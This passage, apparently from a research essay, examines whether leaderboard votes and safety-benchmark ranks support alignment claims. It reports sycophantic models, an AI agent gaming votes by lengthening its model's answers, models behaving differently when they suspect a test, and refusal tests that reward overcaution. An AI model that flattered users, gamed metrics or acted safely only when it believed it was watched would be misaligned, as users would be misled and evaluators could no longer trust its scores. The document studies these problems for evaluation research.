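which is then divided by its typical size across all votes. Using a proportion makes 40 words against 20 a large difference and 520 against 500 a small one. The number of headings, list items and bold phrases enters in the same way, and the votes determine γ for each feature along with the models' strengths.

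LMSYS found a γ of 0.249 for length and at most 0.031 for the other features. An answer that was longer than its competitor by a typical amount therefore had e^0.249 = 1.28 times the odds of winning. That advantage equals about 43 rating points, or six times the gap between first and second place in November 2026. With style control, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The first two places didn't change. Arena has shown style-controlled ratings by default since May 2025.

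Tone matters too. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used a language model to sort answers by tone and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Controlling for tone and emoji as well as formatting lowered Grok 3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7.

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. After accounting for which model had written each answer, they found that bold text, length and a varied vocabulary were each associated with winning. When they adjusted the ranking for every feature they measured, 36 of 116 models moved by ten places or more, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell by 48. These associations are correlations, however. A longer answer may win because it is more complete, and in that case adjusting for length removes a real difference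 in quality.

The adjusted rankings agreed less well with tests of ability than the raw ranking did, though removing pure bias might be expected to improve the agreement. The raw ranking correlated with Epoch AI's capability index at 0.72, the ranking adjusted for formatting at 0.70 and the fully adjusted one at 0.64. Zilinskas and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. A large gap between a model's two ranks shows that its place depends on presentation, but doesn't show that voters were wrong to like that presentation.

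*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of style and content separately, using a language model as judge on a test meant to imitate Arena's voters. Changing one important fact in each of the best-scoring model's answers lowered its score by 13%, while shortening the answers lowered it by 63% and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. The judge's scores depended far more on style than on accuracy. Human voters may be less swayed by style, but a leaderboard that relies on such a judge is weak evidence of honesty.

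### Do voters reward flattery?

Flattery threatens alignment claims more directly than length does, because it conflicts with honesty. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated flattering answers higher in quality, placed more trust in the model that gave them, and were more willing to use it again. Leaderboard voters with the same preference would raise such a model's ranking.

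The effect is weaker in actual votes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI developer Meta, graded 12,759 Chatbot Arena comparisons in which the user had made a claim. The preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did in 28.4% of cases and less in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. In the rest, both answers agreed equally.

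Agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also graded whether each claim was valid. For valid factual claims the gap was 14.2 points, which is appropriate because voters were rewarding the model for confirming something true. They conclude that the data weaken the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

That is fair in general, but there is an important exception. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or a personal conflict, the gap on Chatbot Arena grew to 23.4 points, larger than for any valid claim listed. The gap was also larger in high-stakes conversations (16.3 points) than in low-stakes ones (7.8). In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, the gap for invalid moral claims was −2.3 points. Voters therefore don't inevitably prefer flattery, but on Arena they seem to favour it most when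 an honest friend would disagree. The figure for invalid moral claims may come from little more than 100 comparisons, in which case its standard error is about 7 points.

### What votes still say about helpfulness

Votes still mean something. Chatbot Arena's founders found that its voters agreed well with expert raters. Votes also correlate with ability, at 0.62 in *Safetywashing*, 0.72 on the French arena and 0.73 among the ten fine-tunes in *RSI Arena*. Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between Arena and HELM, a large collection of tests with known answers.

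Votes can also reveal faults that fixed tests miss. The fine-tune with the best score on a hard mathematics exam ranked eighth of ten in the votes, partly because it often used up its allowance on hidden reasoning and had to be stopped and asked for an answer. The lowest-ranked fine-tune often answered in only a sentence or two. A high rank in the votes is evidence of helpfulness, which is one part of alignment.

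A general ranking is much weaker evidence about harm. In the style-controlled ratings of *RSI Arena*, the model trained by Grok 4.7 came second of the ten fine-tunes, and the one trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came last. On StrongREJECT, the Grok-trained model scored 34.4 and the DeepSeek-trained model 12.2, so the more popular model gave more harmful help. A vote on a chat answer also can't show how a model acts under pressure. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests this with tasks that offer two tools, one safe and one that the rules clearly forbid. The safe tool always fails, and increasingly urgent messages press the model to finish.

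The second stage of *RSI Arena* shows what can happen when developers use votes to guide their work. Each agent received the comparisons involving its own model and had three more days to improve it. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and trained its model to write longer responses. Eight of the ten models gained on NVIDIA's assistant in the style-controlled ratings. The correlation between those ratings and progress on ability tests fell from 0.72 before this stage to 0.30 after it, though with ten models the drop could be chance.

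The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 rating points from voters relative to NVIDIA's assistant. Its harmful help on StrongREJECT rose from 2.6 to 24.5, while its honesty score on MASK, a test that pressures models to lie, improved from 63.0 to 79.3. A reader could not have inferred either change from the rating.

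## How far rankings on safety tests can be trusted

Citing a safety test gives an alignment claim firmer support, but a model's score also depends on the requests, the setting in which the model answers, and the scorer, usually a judge with written instructions on what counts as unsafe. Four studies published in 2026 varied these factors to see whether the models' ranking changed.

### Swapping prompts and scorers

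In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) used five tests that all draw their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies. They paired each test's prompts with every test's scorer, which gave 25 versions. They ran 13 open models: four standard chat models, six popular fine-tunes and three "abliterated" models, which had been modified to remove their tendency to refuse. Each model answered each prompt once and all five scorers graded the same answers, so differences between the scorers' results came from the grading alone.

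The scorers had very different thresholds. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer marked nearly every answer to that test's prompts unsafe, because almost any attempt to answer meets its criteria. StrongREJECT's scorer marked about 45% of the same answers unsafe, and JailbreakBench's, which checks for specific harmful details, marked about 12%.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much a model's unsafe rate varied when they changed only the scorer or only the prompts. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points when the scorer changed and 9.9 when the prompts changed. The scorer mattered more for 8 of the 13 models, which is weak evidence by itself, since 13 coin tosses give at least 8 heads 29% of the time. A statistical test that also uses the size of the differences gave p = 0.05. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive, which seems right.

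A strict scorer that raises every model's unsafe rate equally leaves the ranking unchanged, so the study also compared ranks. It left out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which barely separated the models. Across the remaining versions, Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest models, and two of the abliterated models always ranked among the four least safe. WiroAI-Finance, a specialised fine-tune from the middle of the ranking, spanned nine ranks, and two other specialised fine-tunes, Meditron3 and Llama-Finance-8B, spanned six each.

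The rankings are stable at the extremes partly because of the choice of models. A sample that includes models with their refusals removed is bound to contain some large, real differences. Rankings of ordinary fine-tunes may be less stable, more like the middle of this sample.

Agreement between tests also depended on the kind of harm. Different tests ranked the models similarly on fraud, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, but the correlation for privacy was only 0.29. Within a single test, privacy rankings correlated with rankings on other kinds of harm at 0.69. A model's privacy rank therefore depended heavily on which test was used. Many of the disputed answers explained something sensitive without giving usable instructions, and the scorers treated such answers differently.

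### Rewording the judge's instructions

The wording of a judge's instructions matters even when the judge and the definition of harm stay the same. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) compares 12 versions of the instructions for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge used each version to grade six models' answers to 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench test.

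| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Most of the variation came from surface changes in wording, such as calling the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of a "senior AI safety evaluator". Copyright requests were the most sensitive category, with a swing of 39.6 percentage points. It is often debatable whether a paraphrase of a protected text does harm.

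The ranking changed much less than the rates. Zhang measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, 0 when half the pairs agree and −1 for opposite rankings. The mean tau between two wordings was 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 0.96. Six models form 15 pairs, so a change of wording reversed fewer than one pair on average.

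Tau stayed high because strict wordings raised most models' rates together. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 wordings, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for it. The reversals were among the models ranked in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked safer than GLM-5 under nine wordings and less safe under two, and the two tied under one. When Zhang resampled the requests, the order of this pair differed between at least two wordings in 84% of the resamples. In a second experiment that also used different judge models, the mean tau fell to 0.74, which corresponds to about two reversed pairs out of 15.

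Two published safety scores are comparable only if the same judge scored both with exactly the same instructions. Kimi K2.5 had a lower harmful rate than DeepSeek V3 under all 12 wordings of the judge's instructions, but comparing Kimi's highest rate (17.7%) with DeepSeek's lowest (13.3%), which came from a different wording, would suggest the opposite.

A small model's safety ranking can depend heavily on how a test scores answers that are neither harmful nor a refusal, such as nonsense or off-topic text. Some tests give these answers half a point. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) tested 26 open models with up to 4 billion parameters and recalculated the rankings with these answers either given other values, from zero to a full point, or left out.

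One study compared two judges on 16 of its models. With GPT-4o as judge, 55% of the answers on HarmBench were ambiguous, and the gap between a model's best and worst rank averaged 7.4 places. On Simple Safety Tests, a set of short and plainly dangerous requests, only 6% were ambiguous and the gap averaged less than one place. If an unusable answer earns half a point, a weak model can look fairly safe because it can't follow the request. A small fine-tune's safety rank is therefore hard to trust without knowing the share of ambiguous answers.

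### Tests of different risks

Rankings barely agree when the tests cover different risks. Li, Fung and colleagues ran 12 models on four tests of agents in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). AgentHarm measures how far a model carries out harmful tasks for its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent hide hostile instructions in material the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection. ODCV-Bench measures how often an agent breaks rules to reach a target.

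They summarised agreement with Kendall's W. It adds up each model's ranks over all the tests and measures how far these totals spread. If the tests agree, some models collect low ranks everywhere and others high ones, so the totals lie far apart. For m tests and k models,

W = 12 × S / (m² × (k³ − k))

where S is the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their mean. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical, and averages 1/m when they are unrelated. For four tests that is 0.25.

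Li and colleagues found W = 0.10 with p = 0.94, using the 11 models that had completed every test. The p-value means that unrelated rankings would produce at least this much agreement 94% of the time. It isn't a 94% probability that the tests are unrelated. W also converts into the average rank correlation between two tests:

average correlation = (m × W − 1) / (m − 1)

This gives −0.2. InjecAgent contributed little because ten of the 11 models scored zero on it and tied for first. With the usual correction for ties, the published scores give a W of about 0.19 and an average correlation of about −0.1, so the conclusion doesn't change.

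AgentHarm and AgentDojo ranked some pairs of models in opposite order, by margins far too large to be noise. On AgentHarm, where lower is safer, GPT-5.4 scored 4% and Grok 4.20 scored 74%. On AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 followed the hidden instructions every time and Grok 4.20 did so in 40% of cases. AgentDojo's rankings were also consistent across four of its simulated workplaces, with pairwise rank correlations (tau) of 0.76 to 0.92.

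All four tests may still be valid, because a model can refuse a criminal user and still obey a command hidden in an email. But the result undermines any claim that a model is "the safest" if the claim doesn't name the risk.

Tests that measure the same narrow behaviour can rank models similarly. Wang and colleagues compared models' results on AgentHarm with their safety on jailbreak prompts, both of which measure harmful compliance. After adjusting for ability, the rank correlation across 19 models was 0.72, although the interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97.

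### Answer formats and surrounding software

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) asked whether one average safety score would stay reliable if the tests and the software around the model changed. Gringras gave six models four tests, which measured social bias, truthfulness, flattery, and whether models refuse the right requests. Each model ran directly and inside three kinds of scaffold, which is software that makes a model work in steps or check its answers. After exclusions, 60,112 evaluations remained.

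The generalizability coefficient G extends the idea of reliability from test items to whole tests and scaffolds:

G = V / (V + E)

V is the variance of the models' true averages over all tests and scaffolds of this kind. E is the error variance from using only four of each. G can be read as the expected correlation between the models' averages on these tests and scaffolds and their averages on four different tests and four different scaffolds.

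Real differences between models accounted for an estimated 25% of the variance in their average scores (G = 0.251). These differences had a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points (V ≈ 0.0007), smaller than the roughly 4.5 points of variation from the choice of tests and scaffolds (E).

The 95% interval for G, however, runs from 0 to 0.879. Gringras calculated it from only five models because the sixth, Gemini 3 Pro, had no valid results on flattery. Gringras measured those five precisely, with tens of thousands of answers, but this can't show how other models would differ. The estimate also varies a lot with the data and method. It rises to 0.58 without the flattery test, is 0.37 with a different method that includes Gemini, and was zero before Gringras removed faulty records. The reliability of an average safety score therefore hasn't been established, though the data don't show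 that the score is unreliable. Gringras projects a G of 0.51, still modest, for a design with 12 tests and eight set-ups.

A smaller experiment shows that the format of a question can change which model ranks first. Five models answered the same 70 questions about flattery, once by choosing between options and once in their own words. Each score is the share of answers that did not flatter the user.

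| Model | Multiple choice | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% |

GPT-5.2 ranks first in one format and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge graded the free-form ones, so Gringras can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the scorer. This hardly matters to someone comparing published ranks, because format and scorer usually change together.

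The same scaffold can also raise one model's score and lower another's. One scaffold splits a question into parts and often loses the answer options in the process. On the flattery test, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 18.8. Anyone who builds an open model into such software needs test results for the two together.

### Why some figures are high and others low

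The statistics measure agreement on different scales, but they differ mostly because of how much the researchers changed between one ranking and the next.

| What changed | Models | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of one judge's instructions (Zhang) | 6 | Tau 0.89, or 94% of pairs in the same order |
| Wording and judge model (Zhang) | 6 | Tau 0.74, or 87% of pairs |
| Prompts and scorer, for similar harms (Khan and Hadfield-Menell) | 13 | Stable extremes, up to nine ranks of movement in the middle |
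| Property tested and scaffold (Gringras) | 5 | Expected correlation 0.25, interval 0 to 0.88 |
| Type of agent risk (Li and colleagues) | 11 | Average rank correlation of −0.2 to −0.1 |

A tau of 0.89 is therefore no evidence that a safety ranking would hold on a different test. But a large gap on one well-specified test shouldn't be dismissed because of a W of 0.10. Arena ranked 15 open models by their compliance with dangerous requests, using one judge, one set of requests and one setting. The gap between 3.6% and 44.2% compliance would probably remain with a new judge, but the order of adjacent models in the middle of the ranking might change.

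The small number of models limits all four studies. If two tests have an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.9 with six models, and from −0.1 to 0.8 with 13. Kendall's W is also limited by small samples. With 11 models and four tests, W must reach about 0.46 to be significant, equivalent to an average correlation of 0.28, so Li and colleagues could easily have missed weak agreement.

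Wang and colleagues found a misleading correlation among their first seven models. Safety on AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64 with the ability to recognise harmless agent records, so safer models appeared more prone to excessive suspicion. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

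One clear reversal proves that a ranking can change, so a sample of 6 to 13 models is enough to show this. But that sample is too small to estimate how often rankings change among models in general, especially when the researchers picked the models for variety or convenience.

A larger study also found low agreement between safety tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 tests, grouped by what the tests' makers said they measured. Tests of the same ability ranked models consistently, but tests of refusal, bias or recognising unsafe content often correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively, with others in their own group. The findings held separately for models from before and after October 2024.

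Desai and colleagues also found that among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two tests about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. A multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more similarly to other multiple-choice tests than to refusal tests scored by a judge. If two safety tests both use a judge, their agreement may therefore be weaker confirmation than it seems.

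Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on answering harmless ones, so a refusal test alone rewards overcaution. Some scoring formulas reward it even more directly. In R-Judge, a test based on records of agents' work, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. The test's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would catch all the unsafe records and be right 52.7% of the time, for an F1 of 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527) = 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

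### Choosing which result to report

Because safety tests disagree, developers can also select by running one finished model on several tests with several judges and publishing the most favourable result. The reported score may be accurate for that test, but it exaggerates the model's overall safety.

Take a model and a rival that are equally safe overall. The developer has four tests and three judges, which makes 12 results, and always scores both models with the same judge. Suppose that the lead in each result is the sum of two parts:

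lead = test part + judge part

The test part reflects how well the test's requests happen to suit the model. It has a standard deviation of 4 pp and is the same for all three judges. The judge part is separate for each of the 12 results and has a standard deviation of 3 pp. Both parts follow the bell curve and average zero, so a result chosen in advance shows no lead on average. Choosing afterwards changes that:

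1. On each test, the developer keeps the most favourable judge. The largest of three judge parts averages 0.85 standard deviations, or 0.85 × 3 = 2.5 pp.
2. The four remaining results have a standard deviation of about 4.6 pp. The largest of four averages 1.03 standard deviations above their mean, which adds another 4.7 pp.
3. The published lead therefore averages just over 7 pp, although neither model is safer.

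If the developer published the average of all 12 results instead, the expected lead would be zero, with a typical error of √(4²/4 + 3²/12) = 2.2 percentage points.

Unlike the winner's curse on a single test, this inflation doesn't shrink when the tests get longer. Its two parts are real differences among tests and among judges, so adding items only makes the estimates of those differences more precise. A choice between two answer formats would double the number of results to 24.

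In the scores published by Li and colleagues, the safest model varies by test. GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5 Plus tie for safest on AgentHarm, Grok 4.20 is safest on AgentDojo, Claude Opus 4.6 is safest on ODCV-Bench, and ten models share first place on InjecAgent. Developers could therefore advertise first place, at least jointly, on some safety test for 11 of the 12 models. The twelfth, the open model Llama 4 Maverick, came second on ODCV-Bench but was by far the most vulnerable on InjecAgent.

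Regulation does little to stop developers from choosing favorable test settings. Khan and Hadfield-Menell point out that frameworks such as the EU AI Act call for evaluations without defining what counts as valid evidence, so developers keep wide discretion over prompts, scorers, thresholds and what to report. They recommend that developers publish every protocol they considered, their reasons for choosing one, and the results under the alternatives. If a developer doesn't publish this, readers can still check whether it used the same test, judge and settings for its previous model, and an unexplained change is a reason for suspicion. A leaderboard operator that tests every model the same way limits the developer's choices, but the developer can still decide which leaderboard to cite.

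### When models recognise a test

A safety score supports a claim about ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how safely it behaves in ordinary use. The ranking can also change if some models recognise tests more often than others.

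Open models can distinguish test conversations from real ones moderately well. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 37 open models conversations from tests and from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Twenty-four of the 37 models did better than chance, but models with up to 2 billion parameters did little better than chance.

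Much of this skill was recognizing format. The best score fell to 0.622 on prompts where a test-like format no longer indicated a test. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to chance.

To see whether such cues change behaviour, Nayan and colleagues added a sentence to harmful requests and measured how often 35 open models complied. Average compliance was 18.0% without the sentence and 13.2% when it stated that a grader would assess the answer. Compliance fell further, to 12.2%, when the sentence stated that the situation was real, so the models may not have been behaving better because they were being graded. Both sentences may have made the request seem more serious. Nayan and colleagues describe test scores as an optimistic limit on safety in use, but these averages don't support that as a general rule. Individual models can react strongly, though. Presenting requests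 as hypothetical raised Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30 percentage points.

The reasoning that some models write before they answer provides further evidence. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous robot tasks, both in single replies and in continuous control of a simulated robot. Among episodes with visible reasoning, the model wrote that it suspected a test in 19% of the single replies and 6% of the control episodes. All three open models acted unsafely less often in episodes where they wrote this. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of those episodes and 39% of the others.

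Suppose suspicion caused the whole difference between the 24% and 39% unsafe rates, and a model voiced it in 30% of test episodes but never in use. The test would show an unsafe rate of 0.3 × 24 + 0.7 × 39 = 34.5%, though the model's rate in use was 39%. The model would score 4.5 percentage points better than an equally unsafe one that never recognised the test. But suspicion may not be the cause, since an obviously dangerous task may prompt both the suspicion and the refusal. *SayDo* reports no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct behaviour in a test, then guessed that it was expected to pour a liquid, and poured it.

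Experiments that edit a model's written reasoning test more directly whether thoughts about being tested change its behavior, but their results differ. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes two earlier studies of this kind. In one, adding or removing these thoughts changed how often models took covert actions. In the other, on open models that reason before answering, it had at most small effects on the answers. The paper also cites evidence that what a model learns about tests during training may make it behave more safely even when it doesn't say it suspects a test. So this learning may still have affected a model's safety rank even if its written reasoning never mentions a test.

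## Working out the discount on an alignment claim

Luck, tuning to the test, and a weak link between test scores and alignment can each make a high rank overstate a model's advantage in alignment. The calculation below corrects for all three. Its parts are standard, but the combination comes from no published source, and the result is a rough estimate.

The starting point is the model's lead over the average of comparable models, ideally the variants from which the developer chose it.

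1. Subtract any known tuning effect from the lead. If all the comparable models had the same tuning, the effect cancels out and this step falls away.
2. Multiply what is left by the reliability. This is the shrinkage formula, which removes the luck one should expect in a score that high.
3. Divide by T, the standard deviation of the true scores, to express the lead in standard deviations.
4. Multiply by r, the correlation between the true scores and the alignment property in the claim.

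expected alignment = r × reliability × (lead − tuning effect) / T

The result is the number of standard deviations by which the model should exceed the average of the same group. The calculation subtracts the tuning effect before applying the shrinkage because the effect is a known quantity, not luck. Subtracting it in full afterwards would remove too much, because the shrinkage would already have reduced it along with the rest of the lead.

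### The best of 100 variants

Suppose a developer makes 100 variants of one base model and runs them all on a 400-item honesty test. The scores average 78% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the winner scores 86%. The developer publishes the winner and calls it unusually well aligned. Nobody knows of any tuning, and we assume the test has a correlation of 0.5 with another measure of alignment.

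At 78%, the standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22/400) = 2.07 pp, so the error variance is 4.3. The observed variance is 3² = 9. If the errors are independent, luck accounts for 4.3 of the 9 and real differences for the other 4.7. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, half of the error variance moves all the variants together, so luck accounts for only 2.1 of the 9.

| Step | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
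|---|---|---|
| Variance of true scores | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Reliability | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Lead of 8 pp after shrinkage | 4.2 pp | 6.1 pp |
| The same in standard deviations of true score | 1.93 | 2.33 |
| Expected position on the other measure | +0.96 | +1.16 |
| Percentile among the variants | 83rd | 88th |

The raw score is 2.67 standard deviations above average, at the 99.6th percentile. If the errors are independent, the discount reduces this to about one standard deviation above average on the other measure. The winner is probably better aligned than a typical variant, but not exceptionally so.

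The winner's actual position on the other measure can differ a lot from the expected one. With independent errors, it varies around +0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.93, so the winner has an 85% chance of being above average. If the runner-up scored 85%, the winner has only a 54% chance of beating it on the other measure.

The spread of 3 pp is itself an estimate. With 100 variants, the real spread could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6 to 3.5 pp, which puts the reliability between 0.38 and 0.65 and the shrunk lead between 3.1 and 5.2 pp. The percentile hardly changes, because a wider spread makes the lead more credible but also less unusual, and the two effects nearly cancel here.

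A known tuning effect matters more. Suppose the developer gave only the winner extra training on the test's question format, and a comparison with equally trained variants shows that this raised its score by 2 percentage points. The lead before shrinkage is then 6 points instead of 8, and if errors are independent, the winner drops from the 83rd to the 77th percentile.

### The shrinkage step

Picking the best of 100 requires no further deduction, because the shrinkage already covers it. *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) illustrates this with simulated sets of ten pairs, each made up of a true value and a noisy observation. The true value rose by 0.19 per unit of observed value in pairs picked at random and by 0.20 in pairs picked for having the highest observation, so both needed practically the same correction.

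This result assumes that the candidates are drawn independently from a population whose average and spread are known. Senn then considered drugs from a single chemical class, which are much like a family of variants. In one example, the top-scoring drug scores 3 and the others average 1, on a scale where the average drug of any kind scores 0. If the drugs are unrelated, the best estimate for the winner is 2. If they are 100 equally effective drugs from one class, the best estimate is about 1.0, because the other 99 results show how effective the class is. The same reasoning supports shrinking a variant's score towards its own family's average rather than the whole leaderboard's.

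Shrinkage has a long history outside AI. Scientific American's *Stein's Paradox in Statistics* (1977) introduced general readers to the finding that some estimators beat the ordinary average under certain conditions. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examines the formula's merits and limits. Walters's *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics* (2024) surveys the use of these methods to compare teachers, schools, hospitals and judges.

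Simple shrinkage reduces every lead by the same proportion, which can be too large a reduction for a model that really is far ahead. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) gives each entry its own shrinkage parameter as well as one that all entries share. A leaderboard's developer can then allow for a few truly outstanding entries, but someone has to choose how common to assume they are.

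On a fixed test with equal standard errors, shrinking every score towards one average leaves the order unchanged. It can change the order on Arena, where models collect different numbers of votes. Suppose the top models there have true ratings around 1,480 with a standard deviation of 10. One model has 1,500 points from 1,000 votes, and another has 1,497 from 20,000. After shrinkage, the first has an expected rating of 1,489 and the second 1,496, so the second-place model probably has the higher true rating.

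### Choosing the correlation

The correlation r is the least certain number in the calculation and often the most important. The table shows the 100-variant case with other values of r.

| Assumed correlation | Percentile, independent errors | Percentile, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 35th | 32nd |
| 0 | 50th | 50th |
| 0.2 | 65th | 68th |
| 0.5 | 83rd | 88th |
| 0.8 | 94th | 97th |

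A value of 0.5 is not a safe default, because the four agent tests that Li and colleagues compared had an average rank correlation of −0.2 to −0.1. If the honesty test had a similar correlation with the other measure, winning it would not be evidence of better alignment.

Sometimes a reader can estimate r from models that took both tests. The observed correlation is usually too low, because noise in either test hides part of the relationship. Spearman published the standard correction in 1904:

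true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Independent errors widen the spread of each set of scores but leave their covariance unchanged. A correlation is the covariance divided by both spreads, so the errors shrink it. If the honesty test has a reliability of 0.52, the other measure has a reliability of 0.70, and the observed correlation is 0.30, then the corrected correlation is 0.30/√(0.52 × 0.70), or about 0.50.

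This correction fails badly when a reliability is close to zero. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, applied it to two measures of how difficult training images are, separately for each of 100 image classes. In 70 classes it produced impossible correlations, above 1 in absolute value. Li and Ni also proved that the corrected value has an infinite mean squared error even when the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate training runs, because the formula sometimes divides by a number close to zero.

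They propose correcting the correlation only if both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and then using the upper confidence limit of each. In a simulation with 500 units, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.105, with the correlation left uncorrected, to 0.048. In the example here, upper limits of 0.65 and 0.80 would give a correlation of 0.42 instead of 0.50 and put the winner at the 79th percentile.

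Two other problems are harder to fix. The formula assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If one judge grades both tests, its biases can raise the observed correlation, and dividing by the reliabilities then inflates that correlation further. Safety studies also tend to include few models. With 12 models, an observed correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.7, and the correction pushes the upper end past 1. With so few models, a range of assumed values, as in the table, represents the uncertainty better than a corrected estimate.

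The correlation also has to come from models like those in the claim. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) measured correlations between the tasks in BBH, the reasoning collection from version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Removing the effect of model size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Variants of one base model are all the same size, so a correlation across models of many sizes can overstate the correlation among variants. If the 0.5 correlation came from a group whose true scores were three times as spread out as the variants' scores, the earlier formula for narrower groups would reduce it to 0.19. With independent errors, the winner would then be at the 64th percentile.

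### A narrow lead and a large deficit

The discount can remove nearly all of a claim or hardly any of it.

For example, a merge might rank first on the Open LLM Leaderboard average, 0.3 pp ahead of the next model. The standard error of the lead is 0.4 pp, about the same as for the top entry on version 1. The lead is only 0.75 standard errors, so luck could easily produce it even if the developer made no other variants.

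Suppose the true averages of the leading models have a standard deviation of 0.4 pp, which gives a reliability of 0.67. The lead then shrinks to 0.2 pp, or half a standard deviation. If true averages have a correlation of 0.2 with alignment, the merge is expected to be 0.1 standard deviations better aligned than its rival and has a 53% chance of being the better aligned model. That is too close to chance to support the claim, so there is no need to estimate how much contamination the merge inherited.

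Now suppose a model complies with 60% of 400 harmful requests, in a group that averages 25% with a standard deviation of 15 pp. The standard error at the average is 2.2 pp, so the reliability is 0.98 and the model's gap from the average shrinks only from 35 to 34 pp. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found an average rank correlation of 0.84 between different tests of fraud. If the requests concerned fraud, we would expect the model to be at the 97th percentile for unsafe answers on another fraud test, compared with the 99th before the discount.

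Real models show the same stability at the extremes. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell varied the prompts and scorers, the standard deviation in rank was at most 0.78 places for the six most stable models and between 1.30 and 2.57 for the other seven.

Even this strong result supports only a narrow claim. The correlation between privacy tests was 0.29, which would put the same model at the 75th percentile on another privacy test. Running more refusal tests would also not show whether the model is honest, however many were added.

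### Should readers use ranks at all?

Some evidence suggests ignoring safety ranks altogether. *SafetyRepro* (2026) compared three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. Changing only the software and settings used to run the test could produce all six possible orders of the three models. The paper concludes that "safer than" describes a model together with its test set-up, so anyone who makes such a claim has to disclose both.

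Li and Ni found equally large reversals on tests of ability. On a set of school science questions, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but Qwen led by 16.6 points when it contained two. Averaging the two settings put Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hid the reversal. Neither gap was noise, so more questions would not have settled which model was better.

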